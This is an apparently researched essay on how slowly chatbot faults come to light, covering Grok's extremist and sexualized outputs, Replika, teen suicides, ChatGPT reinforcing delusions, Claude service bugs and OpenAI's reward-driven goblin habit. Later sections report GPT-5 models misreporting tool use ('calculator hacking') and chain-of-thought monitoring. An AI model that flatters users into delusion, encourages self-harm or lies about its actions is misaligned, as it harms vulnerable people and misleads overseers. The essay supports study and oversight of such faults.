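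Users did find faults in private use of the next model, Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9. TechCrunch and others read the summaries of its reasoning and found that it seemed to look up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025) recorded that by July 15, six days after the release, xAI had acknowledged this behavior and changed the prompt. xAI fixed a second fault at the same time. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and sometimes found jokes about its earlier posts praising Hitler, then adopted the name it had used in those posts. The deference to Musk was harder to notice than the wrong surname, because an opinion copied from Musk looks like any other opinion unless the product also shows how the model arrived at it.

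### The French post about Auschwitz, November 2025

On Monday, November 17, 2025, Grok posted a reply in French that denied the purpose of the gas chambers at Auschwitz. A user had asked it to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2025). By Wednesday evening the reply had a million views and was still online, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, an AFP story in Justice Info. That day, Paris prosecutors added the reply to an existing investigation of X. On November 20, the French organizations LDH and SOS Racisme announced a criminal complaint in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025). They also referred the matter to the national media regulator.

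The reply stayed up for three days before being deleted, according to Engadget's *Authorities probe Holocaust denial responses from X's Grok*. It was discovered within two days, so X continued to display it for at least some time after prosecutors had publicly identified it. DW reports that Grok later posted a correction, but the chatbot generated that too, so it does not establish that the developer acknowledged anything.

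Deleting a reply also does not make the model less likely to produce similar ones. When Grok expressed doubts about the Holocaust in May, xAI blamed an unauthorized change and said it had dealt with it, so that change was very unlikely to explain the reply six months later. One reply cannot prove a general tendency, but the two French organizations noted that Grok had also recently spread far-right falsehoods about the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015.

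### Edited photographs, May 2025 to January 2026

By early May 2025, users had discovered that Grok would undress women in photographs. A user only had to reply to a woman's picture on X and ask the bot to remove her clothes. Grok refused requests for full nudity but often posted a version of her in underwear or a bikini in the same thread, where she and everyone else could see it. Dubawa (2025), an African fact-checking organization, documented one case in which a woman posted a travel photograph on May 3 and Grok altered it the next day.

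Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, alerted 404 Media to the practice, and the site published *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) on May 6. Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, notes that the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya, where the news site Citizen Digital described it as a local trend. Nobody has established when Grok first accepted such requests, so the discovery lag is unknown.

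Grok then began to refuse some of these requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. But in late December users were again asking for pictures of women and children with their clothes removed, and Grok was again posting them. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) mentions a sexualized image of two young girls from December 28.

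Requests rose sharply after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The estimate is based on 525,000 images that two AI models classified, with a selection checked by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, using a broader definition that included men and children, estimated just over three million sexualized images from a random sample of 20,000. That total includes more than 23,000 images of children, extrapolated from 101 in the sample.

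The company first officially responded on Saturday, January 3. It threatened to suspend users who made illegal images but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On January 8, X restricted image requests to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. On January 14, it said it had blocked everyone from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations.

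The block came two weeks after the surge began, but 253 days after 404 Media's first report. Refusals may have limited the harm for part of that time, though nobody seems to have measured how well they worked. Users had little left to discover in January. In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos*, Vicens and Satter (2026) quote an expert who said he had warned that Grok was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised". New Mexico alleges in a lawsuit that staff also gave warnings, which the companies ignored, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

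xAI may have been slower here because it had less reason to hurry. The February answers and the July posts embarrassed Musk and his companies at once, whereas image editing drew people to the site. On January 6 X's head of product wrote that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, although he did not mention the images. Regulators and a far larger number of victims then made inaction more costly. This explanation is a guess about motives, but OpenAI had also been reluctant to give up a model that users liked.

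The January restrictions covered only what the public could see. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while the app and website continued to make sexual images in private. They counted images on X using data from a company that collects public posts, but outsiders have no such source for the app. Common Sense Media tested Grok in January in the app, on the website and on X, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk unacceptable.

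In June 2026, an investigation found sexualized fakes of famous women still on Grok's platform, according to *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX in November, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026). *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* (Puri, 2026) reports that the states allege Grok produced such images despite the safety measures the companies had promised.

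### What publishing the system prompt changed

Babuschkin argued in February 2025 that users had caught the line about Musk because xAI kept its prompts open. "Open" then seems to have meant only that users could get the chatbot to reveal the prompts, and The Decoder noted that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. xAI began publishing its prompts after the May episode, but users had discovered that fault within hours without them.

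By July outsiders could read Grok's prompt on GitHub. Journalists reported the new line about politically incorrect claims on July 7, and on the morning of July 8 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that users were linking the new instructions to a rightward tilt in Grok's answers. The public had a likely cause before most people had heard of the antisemitic posts, whereas in May it had waited a day and a half for any explanation from xAI. But antisemitic replies had appeared on July 5, before xAI published the line, and the reports came from people reading Grok's answers. The old instructions that xAI eventually blamed came in through other code, so the published file may never have shown them.

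Readers can also miss a bad instruction that is public. During the scandal over images in January 2026, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* examined the safety rules on xAI's GitHub page, which banned sexual material involving children but also told Grok to assume good intent when users asked for pictures of young women. xAI had last updated the page two months earlier, so anyone could have reported the rule in that time, but it received news coverage only after the images did.

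Two episodes in August 2026 involved faults that a published prompt would not have revealed. In mid-August, users got Grok to post offensive messages by exploiting the text of user profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). The harmful instructions came from users rather than from xAI's prompt. On August 24, The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed meaningless replies to a technical glitch. Neither fault has a published introduction date, so it is impossible to say whether users found them faster than earlier ones.

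Publishing Grok's prompts has been more useful for reconstructing changes afterward. According to The Decoder, The New York Times used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions under prompts that xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May 16, 2025 prompt but gave an answer under the July 6 prompt. Across the questions, the newspaper found that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the right. This kind of test can show when a gradual shift occurred, even if no single reply would reveal it, but it cannot detect changes that xAI made outside the published prompts.

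## Harm in private conversations: months to public notice

Grok's extremist posts reached strangers, who had good reason to object, but a chatbot can also do harm slowly, over weeks of private conversation with someone who likes what it writes. In three of the best-documented deaths that families have linked to chatbots, between four and a half months and nearly two years passed before the public learned of the link. Most of this behavior has no firm introduction date, so the intervals below usually run from a death or the earliest complaint.

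### Complaints about Replika

Luka launched Replika in 2017 as a companion app, and users complained from the start that it made unwanted sexual advances. In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) traced these complaints through 154,315 English-language reviews on Google's app store, dated from September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 negative ones. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and the researchers rejected 240 after reading them. The remaining 800 are probably an undercount, because the model may have missed some complaints and the researchers didn't search the long reviews.

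Of the 800 reviews, 177 described advances that continued after the user had objected, and 21 came from people who said they were minors. Some users had told the app to stop, downvoted its messages or set the relationship to "brother", but the advances continued. In 93 reviews, users complained that the advances led to an offer of a paid subscription.

Anyone could read these reviews, but the complaints became widely known only on January 12, 2023, more than five years after Replika's release, when the technology site Vice published *'My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me'* (2023). Luka did not answer Vice's questions. On February 3, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data. The order cited "recent media reports" and tests, according to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023). Luka removed erotic roleplay around the same time, roughly three weeks after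 the first article. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) reports that Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said she had felt the need to set safety standards proactively, but the timing suggests that publicity and the regulator also influenced the decision.

Five years may overstate the delay, because the product changed a good deal. Luka replaced the language model several times from 2020 on, and in September 2022 it let the companions send selfies. Complaints of harassment peaked that December. (The paper gives the date as December 2023, but it also places the peak just before the press coverage, which suggests 2022.) If the selfies turned an occasional nuisance into a serious fault, the press took about four months to notice it. Even at the peak, though, the complaints made up only 2.97% of the month's reviews, and Vice found that most of the reviews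 on Apple's store were positive.

Some users reported Replika's erotic roleplay as harassment, but for many paying customers it was a large part of the product's appeal. After Luka removed the feature, moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted suicide prevention resources for distressed users. In March, Kuyda let anyone who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version, as Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports. She wrote that for many of them the change had been "incredibly hurtful".

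### Deaths that became public through lawsuits

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, used it for months before he died by suicide on February 28, 2024. His family had seen him change during 2023. He quit basketball, his grades fell and he stayed in his room. His parents found him a tutor and a therapist. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, his mother, Megan Garcia, learned only after his death that he had been in a relationship with a chatbot. Tech Justice Law Project's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025) reports that she spent the next two months investigating his digital life. She could recover some of the conversations because his cloud account was linked to hers. Garcia, who is a lawyer, sued the company on October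 22, 2024.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died sixteen weeks before Setzer, but her case became public eleven months after his. Her family sued Character.AI on September 16, 2025. The same day, the family's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center announced two more suits over children who had survived, in *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* (2025). The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) reported Peralta's case that month.

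Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months and that it validated his suicidal thoughts, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). Their lawyer told People magazine that the family had learned of the chatbot's role "only by chance", a remark repeated in CafeMom's *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said it was saddened by the death and conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It published a post about users in crisis on the day of the suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Raine died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the flattering April update, so rolling back that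 update could not have addressed anything ChatGPT had written to him.

| | Product | Death | Lawsuit | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta | Character.AI | November 8, 2023 | September 16, 2025 | 678 days |
| Sewell Setzer III | Character.AI | February 28, 2024 | October 22, 2024 | 237 days |
| Adam Raine | ChatGPT | April 11, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | 137 days |

The time from death to public notice was shorter in each later case. Publicity about Setzer may have prompted other families to look at their children's conversations, and lawyers to take such cases. But three cases are too few to show a trend, and a death in 2025 that takes two years to come to light would not be public yet.

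Courts have established very little about what caused these deaths. The judge in Garcia's case refused to dismiss it on May 21, 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. The ruling let her claims proceed without deciding whether they were true. A trial was due in November 2026, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the app's founders, agreed in principle to settle several of the families' suits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The surviving messages are evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but the settlement leaves open whether those messages led to a death.

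Character.AI had meanwhile added parental controls and other safety features for teenagers, and then barred under-18s from open-ended chat (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Suits against OpenAI have multiplied. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight that state attorneys general announced on a single day in October 2026, along with five from private plaintiffs. The claims in these suits are also allegations.

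### Delusions that ChatGPT reinforced

Some of the first known signs that ChatGPT was feeding delusions came in emails praising it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in their New York Times investigation of OpenAI that Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

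The earliest widely read complaint came around the end of April, when a woman wrote on Reddit's ChatGPT forum that her live-in partner believed the chatbot was giving him the answers to the universe. Other people replied with similar stories about husbands, wives and friends. Rolling Stone reported on the thread in early May, and the New York Times published its first long investigation in June. On August 4, about three months after the first press report and five months after the emails, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. By November the Times had found nearly 50 people who had experienced mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom had died.

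*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use chatbots, notes that the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbot conversations could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. This was a hypothesis, and he did not report cases.

The most detailed evidence of what happens in these conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* by Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026). They obtained the complete logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all. A language model labeled every message, and its labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots wrongly presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and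 showed markers of sycophancy in more than 80%. When users mentioned violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. It usually responded to suicidal thoughts by acknowledging the person's feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm.

Many of the 19 came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press, so these percentages describe severe cases, not ordinary use. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether chatbots flatter people who become deluded more than they flatter everyone else.

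### OpenAI's count of users in crisis

OpenAI searched a large body of conversations for signs of three kinds of trouble and published the results on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
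|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so their numbers cannot be added together. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. When a sign is this rare, even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose that 160,000 of the 800 million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's system caught all of them while wrongly flagging only one in 2,000 of everyone else. It would wrongly flag another 400,000 people and reach the same total of 560,000,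 more than two-thirds of it false positives. The system must also miss some people, which would make the true number higher. Only OpenAI has the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell which error is larger.

The figures also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people in any group of 800 million are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and many of them may have told ChatGPT about a crisis that had nothing to do with it. The figures could help show whether ChatGPT caused harm only if OpenAI compared these users with similar people who did not use the chatbot, or followed the same users over time.

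OpenAI estimated that the latest GPT-5 update had cut unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65% compared with the August 15 version. On a deliberately hard test of such conversations, the new version met the company's standard 92% of the time and the older one 27%. OpenAI wrote the standard with the help of clinicians, who agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the answers they rated. It also said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, so the earlier tests had not covered them, just as they had not covered sycophancy before April.

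### Who could have noticed

Users could recognize Bing's threats as a fault because the threats were unpleasant, but a person whose false belief is growing may find the chatbot unusually perceptive. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites research in which people preferred and trusted flattering answers, and became more confident in their own beliefs after reading them. The emails to Altman fit this pattern well, as does the Reddit thread, in which people mostly wrote about someone else. Someone who believes they have made a cosmic discovery also has no reason to test the chatbot with an absurd question, as other users did in April 2025.

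Relatives may notice that a person has changed, but they usually have no access to the person's chatbot conversations. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents took her to hospital with insomnia, confusion and delusions of grandeur. They had found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months only after confiscating her phone. Some replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Setzer's parents and therapist likewise tried to help him without knowing what he was reading every day.

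Even a reader with the whole log may struggle to identify the reply that caused the harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift toward delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied average about 20,000 messages per person. They found that declarations of affection and claims of sentience tended to come before longer conversations. No screenshot could show that pattern, whereas a few lines were enough to show the problem in the *Avatar* exchange with Bing.

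Doctors hear about some of these conversations, but one patient at a time and in confidence. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They identified 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, and 24 of these interactions entered the records after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The other four were apparently in the hospital's notes about a year before any newspaper wrote about the problem. Nobody had a reason to connect these cases until clinicians noticed a rise in such patients and reviewed the records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Patients may also mention using a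 chatbot without revealing what they tell it, as *The Parallel Consultation* points out.

The developer holds all the conversations. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI could identify dangerous exchanges and flag them for human review, and that it used such technology for copyrighted material but not for self-harm. The October figures show that OpenAI could by then search for signs of suicidal intent on a large scale, but not that it could have done so reliably six months earlier.

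### Whether users would have fallen ill anyway

The main counterargument is that these people were vulnerable and would have suffered with or without a chatbot. John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading the press reports, but he told Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that it never came. He noted that people have long had delusions about radio and television, and that someone who is developing schizophrenia will probably continue to do so even without the chatbot. Press accounts also tend to omit medical history. But Torous regards chatbots as a harder problem than television because they actually reply.

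He and two colleagues proposed four roles that a chatbot can play. A catalyst sets off symptoms in someone who had none, an amplifier worsens existing symptoms, a co-author helps develop a harmful story, and an object is simply what the delusion is about. The objection is strongest when the chatbot is only the object. It is much weaker when the chatbot is an amplifier, because what it wrote may have made the illness worse or longer even if the person would have fallen ill anyway.

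Bergson and colleagues judged the chatbot to be an amplifier for 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, the object for six and a catalyst for only three. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. But 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so most were not healthy when they began, and the comparison does not show that chatbots make healthy people ill. Chatbots may be most harmful when an illness is just starting. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at that stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

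The 28 patients were 0.013% of the 215,712 in the study, which supports Torous's view that such cases are rare in clinics. That share is a minimum, since it includes only people who sought care, were diagnosed with psychosis and had a clinician who recorded their chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure converges with OpenAI's 0.07%, but this means little because they counted patients seen over more than three years whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened, whereas OpenAI counted everyone who showed possible signs in one week, whatever the cause. The cluster of cases after GPT-4o's release is also weak evidence against that model, because the period after the release makes up more than half of the study, ChatGPT's audience was growing throughout, and doctors had started to ask about chatbots.

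Cases in which the patient had no sign of vulnerability can test the objection more directly. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who used ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he had a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced the belief. He spent time in a psychiatric ward, and seven months after his discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job. This is about as close as one case can come to showing that a chatbot triggered the illness, but mania often first appears at that age and can pass without its cause ever becoming clear.

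Other case reports are more ambiguous. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania, but they still consider it unclear to what extent such cases are new illnesses. Aquilina's patient used a chatbot but also had a fever. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man whose mania followed drug use. They judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors, although it had contradicted his doctors' advice.

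Evidence available in late 2026 suggests that chatbots rarely cause psychosis in healthy people and more often worsen an illness that has already begun, but nobody can say how much more often. There is even less evidence on suicide. If more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal intent while using ChatGPT, some of them will die whatever it writes, so a death after such conversations is not enough to show that ChatGPT contributed. It could still have contributed, even if the person had a history of depression.

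Researchers tested whether ChatGPT would affirm delusions by sending three versions of it messages like those a psychotic person might write. Clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions often answered inappropriately, though GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people used.

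## Rare, gradual and hidden faults found by measurement, 2025–2026

People whose delusions a chatbot reinforced seldom saw anything to complain about. Users complained early about some other faults, but their complaints were too vague or contradictory to show the cause. Users didn't complain about a few faults because each answer looked normal. Confirming such faults usually required comparing far more answers than any one user sees.

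### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude sometimes got worse answers than before. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on September 17, traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run its models. These were faults in the service rather than tendencies of a model, but users could not tell the difference, and Anthropic dated the bugs unusually well.

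The longest-lasting bug began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

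Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One was a faulty setting on some servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The other was an old error that sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word. Engineers had unknowingly hidden it in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, and it reappeared when they removed the workaround eight months later, believing they had fixed the cause.

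Users began to report worse answers in August, but the reports at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Negative reports rose sharply on August 29, which was 24 days after the first bug appeared, but Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) described two of the bugs on the company's status page early on September 9 (GMT), 35 days after the first bug appeared. According to the post, Anthropic had opened an investigation the week before.

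Nobody can identify the first complaint that the routing bug caused, because people also complain about Claude when nothing has changed. ChatGPT users made similar complaints in late 2023. The Decoder reports that Anthropic denied such complaints about Claude in April 2024. When users later said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had declined, the company replied that it had changed neither the model nor the systems running it. If those denials were accurate, Anthropic's staff had good reason to doubt later complaints.

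### Why a small share is hard to detect

A rare fault barely changes the overall share of bad answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5% of Claude's answers are bad on a normal day, and that 30% of misrouted answers are bad. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the share of bad answers rises from 5% to 5.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would have to grade about 190,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it. If 16% are misrouted, the share rises to 9%, and about 630 answers from each period would be enough.

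The routing bug also affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so one person might get poor answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform but stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's. Because three overlapping bugs affected different models, users' reports contradicted one another, and no single cause could have explained them all.

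Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and completes the task. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not simply look up the bad answers.

Anthropic corrected the stray characters after three days on its Opus models and eight on Sonnet 4, while the routing bug lasted 30 days. A Thai character in an English sentence is an obvious error, but a mediocre answer might be the best the model can produce. The faulty setting that caused the stray characters may also have been easier to trace, so their visibility probably explains only part of the difference.

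### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code's work worse. On March 4 the company reduced how much the tool reasoned by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It announced the change within the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, so Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Most users still kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

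The next fault came from a bug in Claude Code, which normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. On March 26 Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions when staff ran the tool themselves. Staff needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

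On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction limiting final answers to 100 words unless a task required more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. To investigate users' complaints about Claude Code, staff then ran a broader set of tests in which they removed lines of the system prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and they removed the instruction on April 20. This was the quickest of the three corrections and the only one that came from a test.

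The table gives the time to correction for the faults of both years.

| Fault | Introduction date | Correction | Lag to correction | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | September 4 (fully in place by September 18) | 30 days (44) | Worse answers in some sessions |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | August 28 (Opus), September 2 (Sonnet 4) | 3 and 8 days | Stray foreign characters, broken code |
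| Discarded words | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–5 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | about 10 and 18 days | Uneven quality |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 days | Less capable work |
| Lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 days | Forgetfulness, repetition |
| Word limits | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 days | Slightly worse code |

Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, 50 days after the first change. The company had been looking into reports since early March but had again found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. By then an executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026), and some users said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. Willison (2026) concluded that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

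After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve its models. Those checks would probably not have caught the 2026 faults, which were in the software around the model and did not affect programmers who used the API directly. In 2026 Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems. Engineers could rerun such examples and compare the results, but they could do little with a complaint that Claude had become stupid.

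### Goblins

OpenAI's models developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors, and did so more often with each release. OpenAI observes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that one "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming, so users had little to complain about.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Because words are easy to count, staff could tell that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI did not find the cause until after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, when staff and users noticed a larger increase.

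Mentions of the creatures were concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers that its models had given to the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them.

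OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. A habit rewarded in one situation during training can spread to others. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers in later training, which can reinforce a habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned them even more often than GPT-5.4 although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress them. It published its explanation on April 29, 2026, more than five months after the first count. The discovery lag is uncertain because OpenAI thinks the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

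Sycophancy had also grown gradually before April 2025, but no single word identifies it, so nobody can date its rise as precisely. Even with the creatures, someone had to suspect a particular word before counting it. Only the later investigation found that the models also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

### A misused calculator

Users usually cannot tell when a model claims to have run a search that it never ran, or misreports what a tool returned. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 that December, reports that the reasoning version of the model was deceptive in this way in 1.6% of answers in real use, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. OpenAI measured this by having other models read the chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers, in large samples from a test with users before the release.

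The 1.6% figure covers faults of very different seriousness, from lying about tools to sounding more confident in an answer than the notes justified. It also depends on how well the notes reflect what the model was doing. OpenAI added in April 2026 that monitors could infer somewhat less from GPT-5.2's notes than from GPT-5's.

GPT-5.1 showed an unexpected form of deception that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model misused a calculator tool and presented the result as something else. Users would have had trouble finding it, since the answer could look like any other.

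*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a method that OpenAI developed to find such faults earlier. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and another model labels the replies for known kinds to estimate how common each will be. After the release, the researchers label real conversations the same way to check their forecasts.

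They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They report that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran it afterward, when they already knew of the problem. The forecasts are a stricter test of the method. When the frequency of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the categories that both methods covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had previously caused trouble.

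The method was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which it put at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real service. Tool misuse is especially hard to forecast this way because the simulation has to reproduce the tools as well as the conversation.

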